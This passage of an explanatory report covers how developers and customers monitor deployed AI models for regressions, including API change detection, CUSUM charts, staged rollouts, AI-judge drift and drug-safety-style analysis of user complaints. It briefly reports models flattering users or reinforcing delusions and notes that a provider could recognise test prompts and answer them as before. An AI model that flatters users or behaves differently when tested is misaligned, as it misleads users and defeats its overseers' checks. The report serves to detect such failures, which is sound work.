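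Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host, even though the published weights don't change. Most of the endpoints served such models, but that doesn't fully explain their share of the changes. The 33 endpoints run by OpenAI and xAI had one suspected change between them, or about 0.1 per endpoint per year, compared with 1.1 for the other providers. OpenAI's endpoints had none, and they included a dated version of GPT-4o that later returned 129 different system fingerprints in two months. The two periods don't overlap, but the contrast suggests that many of those fingerprints reflected changes with little effect on the answers.

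The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier alarms. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The 37 cases are therefore strong evidence that the output changed, but the causes remain mostly unknown.

In a shorter study, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days using tied prompts and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. The company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. A customer who didn't read the changelog could have kept using the old name without knowing that the model behind it had changed.

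### From an alarm to a regression

An alarm shows that something changed, not that the model got worse, since an improved model would also set it off. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged an endpoint run by Parasail, a hosting company, which confirmed that it had changed hardware providers after a machine failed. One of the 37 alarms in the larger study apparently came from a superficial change in how the endpoint displayed tokens, since the probabilities stayed the same. Miao and colleagues found that minor changes in settings could make an unchanged model fail their test.

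The 2023 dispute over whether GPT-4 had lost ability or only changed its behavior shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has become better or worse. A revised version of the study behind it, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), added non-prime numbers to the arithmetic test and still found that accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* had found the March version no better than guessing, but it used only non-primes without small factors. More than four-fifths of the non-primes in the range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so the revised test was much easier. The June version also usually did not follow the instruction to reason step by step, which would have lowered its accuracy even if its ability was intact.

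The revised coding results are clearer. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as delivered and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. Once the researchers removed the formatting marks and other text around the code, the share rose from 52% to 70%. The June version wrote better code and was worse at following the instruction to return only code. (The study compared two versions that OpenAI had labeled separately, so it is evidence of how much an update can change, not of secret changes.)

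The customer therefore has to follow up an alarm by testing the model on its own work. Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort customers' letters. It prepares 1,000 old letters with known correct categories, runs them through the model when monitoring begins, and saves the answers, because the old version may no longer be available when an alarm comes. It also groups the letters by the harm a mistake would cause. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, found that tests of specific risks can reveal regressions that overall scores miss. For example, an updated model could sort more letters correctly overall but start misfiling complaints that have a legal deadline.

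When a check raises an alarm, the insurer repeats it to rule out a temporary fault, asks the provider what changed, and runs the letters through the model again. It then compares the old and new error rates with a non-inferiority test. With 1,000 letters and an error rate of 5%, it would need a margin of about 3 percentage points for an unchanged model to have a 90% chance of passing. The small groups of high-risk letters need wider margins or more examples. If the new version fails, the insurer can move to another version or host and send the provider the letters the model got wrong.

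If another AI model grades the answers, a shift in scores may come from a change in the grader rather than in the served model. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies this problem. The insurer can have the grader score the saved answers again. If the new scores differ from the original ones by more than the grader's usual variation, the grader has changed.

The insurer should also run its letters every month or so, even without an alarm, because the cheap checks can miss real regressions. A one-token reply may not reveal a fault that appears only late in a long conversation. A provider that recognized the test prompts could keep answering them as before. Checks of an API also reveal little about an app built on the same model. When Claude Code got worse in spring 2026, the API was unaffected.

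## Monitoring performance in live use

Unlike outsiders who send fixed prompts, a developer can study real conversations and measure how often its product fails in actual use, including inside the app and late in long conversations. It has to decide what to measure, which conversations to examine, what to compare them with and how large a difference should trigger an alarm.

### Choosing the measure, sample, baseline and threshold

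A developer can monitor inputs (what users send), outputs (what the model replies) or outcomes (whether the replies were right). Software can measure inputs and outputs immediately across every conversation, for example the share of questions in Spanish or of requests refused. Only outcomes show whether the product has become worse, but checking each one requires a known correct answer or a reviewer.

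*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing first for any change in the data and then, only if there is one, testing whether performance has fallen by more than a preset margin. This order reduces the number of labels (known correct answers) needed, and it makes sense for a diagnostic model that stays the same while its patients change. It would be a mistake after an update, because a model can get worse while users keep asking the same questions.

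The sample should be random, because reviewers who read only the conversations that users complained about would miss every failure that users didn't notice. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Google health researchers Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) also call for proactive monitoring alongside complaints. But even a random sample can hide a problem that affects only one group. *Who Drifted* simulated a loss of quality confined to one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, even when an expensive AI judge graded 30% of the items. A monitor that followed each topic separately could detect it at the same cost, even with the stricter threshold that following many topics requires.

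The baseline could be last month's performance or the performance at launch. Last month's data reflect current users better, but comparing each month only with the one before can miss a slow decline, as with bio-creep.

A fixed threshold can also mislead. Tzanis and Klontzas (2025), in *ReclAIm*, built a system of AI agents that retrains a medical-imaging model when any of several measures falls by more than 5%. The system flagged 8 of 18 models. For 6 of those 8, the new images were drawn at random from the same collection as the old ones, so nothing had changed over time. A sensible threshold depends on the number of cases, the number of measures and how often someone checks them.

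### The cumulative-sum chart

Suppose reviewers grade 1,000 random conversations a day and normally find failures in 2% of them. An update raises the rate to 3%. The expected number of failures rises from 20 a day to 30, but on ordinary days the count already varies between about 11 and 29. One bad day is therefore weak evidence, while several slightly bad days in a row are much stronger. The cumulative-sum control chart (CUSUM) adds them up:

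S(new) = max[0, S(old) + x − 0.025]

The total S starts at zero. After each graded conversation, it becomes max(0, S + x − 0.025), where x is 1 if the conversation contained a failure and 0 if it did not. The value 0.025 is midway between the normal failure rate of 2% and the 3% rate that the developer wants to detect. At a 2% failure rate, S tends to fall and keeps returning to zero. At 3%, it rises by an average of 5 for every 1,000 conversations. Because S can't go below zero, a long good period doesn't delay the detection of a later decline.

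If the alarm threshold is 15, the chart takes an average of about 2,550 conversations, or two and a half days, to detect the rise to 3%. If the rate stays at 2%, a false alarm occurs on average once in about 388,000 conversations, or roughly every 13 months. With a threshold of 10, the delay would shrink to about 1.6 days, but false alarms would come every six weeks. (These figures assume that failures are independent and that S is at zero when the rate changes.)

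A rule that judged each day separately would need a threshold of at least 34 failures in a day to keep false alarms about as rare, and it would take about four days on average to detect the same rise. Even with the faster chart, a product with 10 million conversations a day would produce about 250,000 extra failures in the two and a half days before detection. If reviewers graded only 100 conversations a day, detection would take 25 days.

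The chart also depends on an accurate baseline. A developer who estimates the normal rate from 8,000 conversations could easily find 2% when the true rate is 2.3%. With the same threshold of 15, false alarms would then occur about once a month.

Some failures are more likely in certain conversations. Risk-adjusted charts, developed for surgery, account for each patient's expected risk, so a surgeon doesn't set off the alarm just by accepting sicker patients. A chatbot developer could similarly set a higher expected failure rate for legal questions than for recipes. Vaccine-safety researchers use related sequential methods to watch for side effects as reports arrive.

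### Comparing versions during a staged rollout

A chart that compares this week with the past can't separate the effect of an update from everything else that has changed. Suppose an update goes out in September, just as students return with harder questions that would have raised the old version's failure rate from 2% to 3%. The chart would probably raise an alarm within days, and the developer might withdraw a harmless update. If the questions became easier instead, the chart could miss a harmful update. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes the same weakness in hospital studies that report fewer deaths after prediction software is introduced, because they can't separate the software's effect from other changes in care.

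In a staged rollout, the developer gives the new version to a random share of users while the rest keep the old one. Both versions then handle questions from the same week, under the same news events and outages. In the September example, both would fail 3% of the time.

The random assignment matters because hospitals and users differ. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined an update to a widely used model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model is made by Epic, a medical-records software company. The new version beat the old one on every measure, but its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 between hospitals. (AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the condition than to one without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing.) If Epic had compared the new version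 at one hospital with the old version at another, the difference between the hospitals could have hidden the difference between the versions. Testing a new chatbot version on people who volunteer for early access would cause a similar problem, because they probably use the chatbot more heavily than other people and for different tasks.

The fairer comparison needs more data. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% in a single test, reviewers would have to grade about 5,000 conversations from each version. If they knew the old rate exactly and could rely on it to stay the same, they would need only about 2,400 conversations from the new version. For a large product, the extra grading seems worth doing to learn whether the update caused the change.

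When everyone receives an update at once, the developer loses the chance to compare it with the old version in live use and to limit any harm. The developer can recover part of the comparison by keeping a random 1% of users on the old version for some weeks, or by running the old version on a sample of current prompts without showing users its answers. With the second method, the developer can compare individual replies but can't see how users would have reacted or how a long conversation would have developed. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues include silent trials, in which a new version runs unseen on real cases, among the possible steps before a broad release.

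A staged rollout usually lasts only days or weeks, but according to Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, users keep adapting their prompts and expectations as they gain experience with a new model. The rollout would therefore miss a problem caused by habits that take months to form, and the problem would appear only after the old version was gone.

### What live use of medical AI has shown

Monitoring of medical AI appears to be patchy. Dolin and colleagues cite a review of 692 public FDA summaries of AI healthcare tools, which found that only 62 (9%) included a post-deployment surveillance plan, in the form of a prospective study after release. Some other manufacturers may monitor their devices without saying so in these documents. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing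 it in 2024, though most of those had no continuous way to detect drift. According to Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) in *State of the AI*, even Mayo Clinic, which has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into use since 2019, has only recently given monitoring more attention.

One of the largest studies of a deployed model concerns the Care Assessment Needs score, which the US Veterans Health Administration uses to identify patients at high risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. The agency trained it on 2016 records and introduced it in January 2019. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the unchanged formula to more than 5 million veterans a year. Among patients in the top tenth of risk, 18.3% were later hospitalized or died in the 2016 data, compared with 15.7% for scores from December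 2019 and 14.3% for scores from December 2020.

The model caught about 48% of all hospitalizations and deaths in both 2016 and 2020, so it had not necessarily become worse at recognizing sick patients. But these outcomes had become rarer, falling from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%, and this alone would have reduced the 18.3% figure to about 15%. Even so, Kolla and colleagues estimate that the score wrongly flagged about 18,000 more veterans in 2020 than in 2016.

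The evidence for other deployed models is weaker. Kolla and colleagues mention a widely used sepsis model that produced more alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which probably disrupted care. The model may have become less reliable, but patients were also sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose AUROC was about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use, ranging from 0.66 to 0.74. A developer who compared one good period with one bad one could have mistaken this variation for a regression.

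### Input alarms and actual loss of accuracy

Since correct answers are scarce, many medical monitoring systems track changes in the inputs instead. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* shows that control charts can detect obvious changes, such as a switch from adults' chest X-rays to children's. Detecting such a change does not establish whether the model has become less accurate.

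In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system before and after COVID-19 arrived. Their test, which combined the images with the model's outputs, detected the first wave after a delay, although the model's AUROC, averaged over 14 conditions, hardly changed. They argue that such an alarm is still useful as a prompt to retest the model, particularly when nobody has recent labels. The test needs a lot of data. With 500 images, it never detected an increase in the share of male patients, and with 4,000 it did so only once the increase reached 40%.

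In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) compared alarms with measured harm more directly. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as adding blur or changing the brightness, and ran the altered images through two public models. A monitor of the models' internal representation of the images raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a monitor of the models' outputs did so in 52%. The researchers then made six changes to the internal representation that mathematically could not affect the outputs. The representation monitor raised an alarm for all six, and the output monitor for none.

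A shift in the average predicted probability best predicted a rise in the models' prediction error. Neither measure of the internal representation predicted that error better than a simple average of past results. But one of them best predicted losses in AUROC, so no single monitor was best for every kind of harm. The changes were artificial, and both models were too inaccurate on these images to meet the study's quality standard. Even so, the six harmless changes show that a statistically sound alarm can be unrelated to performance, so an input alarm, like an alarm from fixed prompts, is only a reason to test accuracy.

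### Delayed and altered labels

The outcome needed to check a prediction may arrive late. The veterans' score predicts events over 90 days, so a hospital must wait three months to fully grade today's predictions. A CUSUM chart that needs two and a half days of graded cases would then raise its alarm about three months after an update. Many chatbot answers are never graded, because the company doesn't learn whether the user's lawsuit succeeded or the rash went away.

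Automation can also remove a source of labels. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals normally check quality by looking for discrepancies between reports, but they can no longer do this once radiologists stop reading the X-rays that software classifies as normal. The paper suggests that radiologists read a random sample of those X-rays, which would provide new labels within days.

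Monitoring is harder when a prediction changes the outcome. Suppose a model warns that 1,000 patients may develop sepsis, and 300 of them would do so without treatment. Doctors act on the warnings and prevent 100 cases. The records now show 200 cases, so the share of correct warnings appears to be 20% instead of 30%. It would appear even lower if the doctors prevented more cases. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version may underestimate the risk of sepsis in patients with the same warning signs.

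This effect probably occurs in practice, although its size is hard to measure. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of TREWS, a sepsis warning system, that included 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment for other differences. Clinicians were not assigned at random to respond quickly, so the alert may not account for the whole difference. The veterans' score could have a similar effect because the agency uses it to help plan care for high-risk patients, and good care could prevent some of the predicted hospitalizations.

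A hospital could measure the effect of its alerts by withholding a random share of them, but this would rarely be ethical for a dangerous condition. It could instead ask doctors to judge whether each alert was reasonable given the information available at the time. Similarly, when a chatbot tells a user to go to an emergency room, reviewers can grade the advice from the symptoms the user described, without knowing what happened next.

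### Monitoring with an AI judge

Using an AI model to grade live conversations, as in the sample plan's tests, makes the 1,000 daily grades in the earlier example affordable. But the grading model makes mistakes and can itself change.

A small change in the judge can look worse than a real regression in the product. Suppose a judge catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of good replies. When the product's true failure rate is 2%, the judge flags 3.6% of all replies. If the true rate rises to 3%, it flags 4.3%. If the true rate stays at 2% but the judge becomes slightly stricter and wrongly flags 3% of good replies, it flags 4.5% of all replies.

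Such changes can be much larger. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, describe an audit of three commercial programs that write doctors' notes, in which changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested four successive releases from the AI company MiniMax as judges and found no reliable improvement from one to the next. The latest changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers it was comparing. Asking a judge several times helped little, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. One small model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

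Re-scoring saved answers, as the insurer could do, also works in continuous monitoring. *Who Drifted* uses a fixed set of answers that people have already scored and that an update to the product can't affect. In its main tests, the set held 200 answers, and the current judge re-scored one of them for every five live items. If the new scores on the fixed answers trigger an alarm before the live monitor does, or within a set period afterwards, the method attributes the change in scores to the judge.

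The method worked well when it had enough fixed answers. When a stricter scoring prompt made a healthy product appear to decline, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in every run on summaries. With only 50 fixed answers and one re-scoring for every 20 items, the live monitor usually reacted first. Under these conditions, the method wrongly identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers with a simulated harsher judge. A common alternative, repeating a simple significance test after every new score, gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

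The method also attributes a change in scores to the judge when the judge and the product change together, because the live scores are then unreliable. A developer who stopped investigating there could miss a real regression. The developer should re-grade recent conversations using the old judge, if it is still available, or human graders.

Another limitation of fixed answers is that they show only whether the judge still grades old cases as it did before, not whether it can grade the conversations users have now. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians also review new cases. When a chatbot's judge reports more failures, the two checks together suggest where to look for the cause.

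| Judge's scores on fixed cases | Human reviewers' failure rate on fresh cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Higher | The product has become worse, or users are asking harder questions |
| Shifted | Same | The judge has changed |
| Shifted | Higher | The judge has changed, and so has the product or the mix of questions |
| Same | Same | Chance, or the judge is misreading a new kind of conversation |

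During a staged rollout, the old version's results can separate a worse product from harder questions.

The human reviewers should not see the judge's verdicts, and their sample should include replies the judge passed. Judges can be particularly bad at detecting omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test in which eight judge designs could barely distinguish a complete medical note from the same note with a fact removed. In another study, judges passed at least 89% of the answers physicians had rated unsafe. If an update made a product omit more warnings, the scores from judges like these might not change.

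Abou Mrad and colleagues propose a CUSUM chart to track how often clinicians disagree with the judge. This requires a lot of human review. In the earlier example, the judge misses 20% of failures, so about 4 in every 1,000 replies it passes are bad. If it began to miss 40%, that number would rise to about 8. Reviewers would have to read roughly 2,500 passed replies to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in a single test. Abou Mrad and colleagues also want developers of clinical AI to set rollback criteria in advance and apply them when clinical performance falls short, even if the judge's scores have improved.

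## Turning user reports into signals

Reviewers and AI judges usually read only a sample of conversations, so they seldom see rare failures. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and gives dangerous advice in one of every 100,000. About 100 users a day would receive such advice, but reviewers reading 1,000 random conversations a day would find a case only about once every 100 days. Some of those users would notice and might report it if the product made that easy. Most of them probably wouldn't, which is why the drug-safety method compares what people complain about instead of how often they complain.

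### What a report should contain

| Field | Purpose | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model and the harness | Counting reports separately for each version | The product, automatically |
| Date of the conversation | Matching late reports to the right version | The product, automatically |
| Kind of use, such as coding or health advice | Comparing similar conversations | The user, from a short list |
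| Type of harm, from a fixed list | Counting similar complaints together | The user, with a reviewer checking |
| Severity | Reading the most urgent reports first | The user, with a reviewer checking |
| Random codes for the user and the conversation | Removing duplicates | The product, automatically |

Users rarely know which model version they are using, so the product has to record it. Public collections of AI incidents mostly lack this information. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) lists the main fields of the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports about harm from AI. These fields include the date, a description, and the alleged developer and victims, but not the model version, so an analyst can't use them to compare an update with the previous version.

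The categories of harm can't be too broad or too narrow. A category called "bad answer" would hide a rise in flattery, and one called "praised a bad business plan" would rarely receive enough reports to analyze. Drug regulators use a standard medical dictionary with several levels of detail. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), screening at the second-finest level has worked well. The agency also suggests that analysts may combine terms that people filing reports couldn't reliably tell apart. A chatbot developer might similarly have to combine "flattered me" with "agreed with something false."

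Duplicate reports can come from one angry user who reports the same conversation 20 times, or from thousands of people who report a screenshot they saw online. Counting each conversation once solves the first problem. Accepting most reports only from inside the conversation reduces the second, but the developer also needs a separate form for people who weren't in the conversation. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone whose partner has been told by a chatbot for two weeks that they are a "chosen one". The person reporting this may have no transcript and no idea which version was involved, and the developer may have updated the model during those two weeks.

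A thumbs-down already comes with the version, the date and the conversation, and clicking it takes less effort than filling in a form. But it doesn't show whether the answer was false, rude or simply unwelcome. It is also a poor measure of flattery, because a flattered user is more likely to click thumbs-up. If the developer trains the model on these ratings, fewer thumbs-downs may only show that the model has become better at pleasing people. The developer could learn more by asking users who click the button to choose a reason from the list of harms. The developer should also let people report old conversations, since a user may discover only weeks later that the advice was wrong.

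Complaints on social media can reveal problems nobody thought to list, and they helped OpenAI notice the flattering update of April 2025. Dai, Raji and colleagues argue that this problem was unusually well suited to spreading on social media, because it affected many kinds of users and produced funny or shocking examples. A fault that affects a small group, or develops over months, is less likely to spread. They contrast the April update with Reddit posts about people who developed "spiritual delusions" while using ChatGPT. The posts reached national magazines but did not lead to a comparable public response from OpenAI, although that problem was also harder to fix.

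Even a systematic study of public posts can't show how common a problem is. Dai, Raji and colleagues describe an analysis of Reddit's ChatGPT forum. It found that posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support increased substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, but couldn't establish whether the model caused the increase. Counts of news stories have a similar weakness. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database receives more reports when AI attracts more attention, and may miss more incidents as they become too routine for journalists to cover.

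### Comparing shares of reports

Disproportionality analysis starts from a two-by-two table. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | About flattery | About anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | a = 60 | b = 1,940 | 2,000 |
| Other versions | c = 400 | d = 39,600 | 40,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides flattery's share of the reports about the new version by its share of the reports about other versions:

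PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 3% / 1% = 3.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares, dividing the reports about flattery by the reports about everything else:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (60 × 39,600) / (1,940 × 400) ≈ 3.06

The two are close whenever the harm makes up a small part of all reports.

The information component (IC) compares the observed number of reports with the number analysts would expect if flattery had the same share everywhere. The new version has 2,000 of the 42,000 reports, so it should have the same fraction of the 460 reports about flattery, or about 21.9. A common form of the calculation, given in *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of diabetes drugs, is:

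IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)] = log₂(60.5 / 22.4) ≈ 1.4

An IC of 0 means the observed number matches the expected one, and each additional point doubles the ratio of observed to expected. Here, an IC of 1.4 means about 2.7 times the expected number. This ratio is slightly lower than the PRR, mainly because the expected number includes the new version's own reports.

The added halves matter when there are few reports. If analysts expect 0.1 reports of some harm and one arrives, the raw ratio is 10. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* warns that such inflated ratios cause the PRR and ROR to produce many false alarms for very rare events. Adding the halves lowers the ratio to 1.5 / 0.6, or 2.5. If 100 reports arrive when analysts expect 10, the halves only lower the ratio from 10 to 9.6.

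Statisticians call this Bayesian shrinkage. The analyst starts by assuming that the new version is no different from the others, and gives up that assumption only gradually as reports accumulate. Another method, the multi-item gamma-Poisson shrinker, bases its starting assumption on how much the ratios vary across all the products and harms in the database. Both methods pull extreme ratios toward a typical value, most strongly when there are only one or two reports.

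Analysts also need to decide when a ratio is high enough to investigate. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review of the methods, gives the usual thresholds.

| Measure | Usual threshold | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with a chi-square of at least 4 and at least 3 reports | PRR of 3.0, chi-square of about 70, 60 reports |
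| ROR | Lower end of the 95% interval above 1, with at least 3 reports (sometimes 5) | Lower end of 2.3, 60 reports |
| IC | Lower end of the 95% interval above 0 | Lower end of 1.0 |

Chi-square measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce, and a value of 4 corresponds roughly to the usual 5% test. For the IC, the lower end is:

lower end = IC − 3.3 / √(observed + 0.5) − 2 / (observed + 0.5)^1.5

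The gamma-Poisson method typically requires the lower end of its own interval to be at least 2.

Flattery passes all three thresholds in the table by a wide margin. The PRR and ROR would have flagged it much sooner, after only 200 reports about the new version, 6 of them about flattery. At that point the lower end of the IC would have been just below zero, so an analyst using the IC would have waited for a few more reports.

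The European Medicines Agency says the choice of thresholds affects performance more than the choice of measure. If a developer screens 40 types of harm each month and flags any whose ROR interval lies above 1, it can expect about one false alarm a month even if nothing has changed. The agency advises reducing false alarms by requiring more reports instead of a higher ratio, since a high ratio would exclude harms that have become only moderately more common.

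### What a high ratio can mean

A PRR of 3.0 means that flattery makes up three times as large a share of the new version's reports, which can happen for several reasons. It doesn't mean that the new version flatters users three times as often. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses* criticizes studies that treat such ratios as estimates of risk or proof of a cause. The European Medicines Agency notes that the ratios correlate with the risks found in more careful studies, so a high ratio is still a good reason to look further.

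Publicity is one possible reason. If a newspaper reports that the new version flatters people, users will start noticing and reporting flattery they would previously have ignored.

The new version may also have different users, which can distort the PRR. Suppose flattery makes up 3% of reports about personal advice and 0.5% of reports about coding, whichever version people use. If a fifth of the reports about the other versions concern personal advice and the rest concern coding, flattery makes up 1% of those reports. If the proportions are reversed for the new version, flattery makes up 2.5% of its reports. The PRR is then 2.5, although the versions don't differ in either kind of use. A developer can avoid this error by calculating a separate PRR for each kind of use, which is why the report needs that field. Drug researchers do something similar. *Early postmarketing reporting patterns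 of resmetirom in FAERS*, for example, restricts some of its comparisons to reports about patients with the same condition.

An improvement can raise the ratio too. Suppose half of all reports are normally about needless refusals, and an update stops them. The new version receives 1,000 reports instead of 2,000, so its 20 reports about flattery make up 2% of the total instead of 1%. The PRR is 2.0 and the chi-square is almost 10, so the usual rule flags flattery even though the model flatters people no more than before.

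Someone therefore has to read the reports behind a high ratio. Unlike doctors, a chatbot developer can also replay the conversations on both the old and new versions and compare the answers. Replaying only the 60 reported conversations would bias the comparison against the new version, because it is already known to have failed in them. The developer should also replay the reported failures of the old version, or use fresh prompts on the same subjects.

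### When every kind of complaint increases

Disproportionality analysis can miss an update that makes everything worse. Suppose the new version flatters more, makes more mistakes and ignores more instructions, and users file three times as many reports of every kind, 6,000 in total instead of 2,000. Flattery still accounts for 1% of reports. For flattery and every other harm, the PRR and ROR are 1.0 and the IC is 0, so nothing is flagged.

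Knowing the number of conversations solves the problem. The table uses assumed counts of 100 million conversations for the new version and 2 billion for the other versions.

| | Other versions | New version: only flattery rises | New version: everything gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Reports about flattery | 400 | 60 | 60 |
| Flattery's share of reports | 1% | 3% | 1% |
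| PRR for flattery | – | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Reports per million conversations | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Flattery reports per million conversations | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Flattery reports triple in both cases, but the PRR shows the increase only when other complaints stay the same. A developer should therefore track reports per million conversations, both in total and for each type of harm. This is easier for a chatbot than for a drug because the developer can count every conversation, while a drug regulator may know only roughly how many people take a medicine.

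The European Medicines Agency likewise suggests that regulators watch the total number of reports about a product, which could reveal a manufacturing fault or a change in how people use a medicine. It warns that the number can also jump because of fast-growing sales, duplicate reports or publicity about an unfounded fear. A staged rollout that randomly assigns users to model versions avoids much of this problem, but publicity can still distort the comparison if users know which version they have and have read that it is bad.

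The more often people report, the sooner a problem shows up in the rates. If the developer of the product with 10 million conversations a day gives the new version to 1% of users, that version will have had 300,000 conversations after three days. At the rates in the table, an unchanged version would have received about 6 reports by then, and the version that is worse at everything about 18. An unchanged version would receive 18 reports by chance less than once in 10,000 trials, so the developer could stop the rollout.

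A rise in flattery alone would take much longer to detect. After another seven days at 10% of users, the developer would expect only one or two reports about flattery from an unchanged version and about four from the worse one. The evidence would become clear only some days after the full release. These rates are invented, and an easier reporting form would shorten the delay. For a single behavior, though, a random sample of graded conversations could well be faster. User reports are more useful for failures too rare or too unexpected for the graders to find.

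Comparing versions also fails when they share the same fault. If a developer changes the system prompt for every version on the same day, every version may start flattering users. Neither the PRR nor a comparison of rates between versions would show the change, so the developer also needs to compare each version's rate with its own rate from earlier weeks.

### Proposals for AI

No published study appears to have run disproportionality analysis on reports about language models. A lack of data is one likely reason. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no public system in mainstream use that collects individual reports about a particular AI product and analyzes them together. A large developer has enough complaints to run the analysis itself and may do so privately.

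Dai, Raji and colleagues propose a system called aggregated individual reporting, in which people affected by an AI product describe their experiences and an administrator looks for patterns as the reports arrive. A pattern that meets a set condition leads to action, such as a rollback. The administrator could be the developer, an organization that uses the product, or an outside body such as a government agency. A developer knows exactly when it changed the model and can fix it, but can also ignore or conceal what the reports show. An outside body doesn't have this conflict of interest, but it has to learn almost everything from the reports and may run out of money.

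A hospital system has tried part of this approach with software that writes notes on doctors' appointments. Researchers grouped clinicians' written feedback by topic and found types of error that might affect patient safety. They analyzed the feedback after collecting it, so the study doesn't show how quickly a live system would have raised an alarm.

The proposal depends on combining the reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, passes each complaint to the company concerned, which has to respond. But Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns in the complaints, although academics have found troubling ones. Similarly, a chatbot developer could answer every complaint and still not notice that an update had caused half of them.

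Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a statistical test for such a system. It looks for groups of people who report harm more than their numbers would suggest. For each group, the test asks whether

group's share of reports > β × group's share of users

where β is a factor chosen in advance. One version of the test uses the betting method behind e-values, with a bet after every report and a stricter threshold when there are more groups.

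A group may also report more because its members are quicker to complain. If a group files at most b times the average number of reports per actual harm, its true risk is at least β / b times the average. For example, if the test finds that a group files more than 1.75 times its share of reports, and the group is at most 1.25 times as likely as average to report a given harm, its risk is at least 1.4 times the average. An analyst can't determine b from the reports alone, so they have to assume a value or find other evidence.

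Dai, Gradu and colleagues replayed US reports from 2021 of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set β to 2. The betting version of the test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. But the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, which doctors had first noticed in individual patients. The result therefore shows that the test can quickly identify the groups affected by a known problem, but not that it would have discovered the problem.

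A developer could adapt the test to model updates by treating users of the new version as the group and counting conversations instead of people. In the example above, the new version has 4.8% of all conversations. If everything gets worse, it receives 13% of all reports, or 2.7 times its share. If only flattery rises, its share of all reports is normal, but it receives 13% of the reports about flattery. Running the test on all reports and on each type of harm would detect both problems. During a randomized rollout, the assumption about reporting habits is also much safer than for age groups, because chance decides who gets which version.

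In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue for a government system to collect reports of harm from AI. They say regulators can't list every possible harm in advance, so reports of actual harm would show them where to look. Companies could also learn from one another's failures. They propose making reporting mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. Cost and underreporting are two obstacles. By one estimate, a federal system for reporting cyberattacks will cost billions of dollars over ten years, although Bommasani and colleagues think its benefits are likely to be far greater. Some evidence also suggests that people often fail to file even mandatory reports of vaccine reactions.

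They recommend starting with a small, precisely defined set of harms, because some earlier systems collected so many loosely defined reports that the important ones were hard to find. This makes sense for an agency whose staff have to investigate each report, but it is less suitable for disproportionality analysis, which needs many ordinary complaints for comparison. A database that accepted only reports of physical injury could show an increase in injuries, but not that flattery made up a larger share of user complaints than before.

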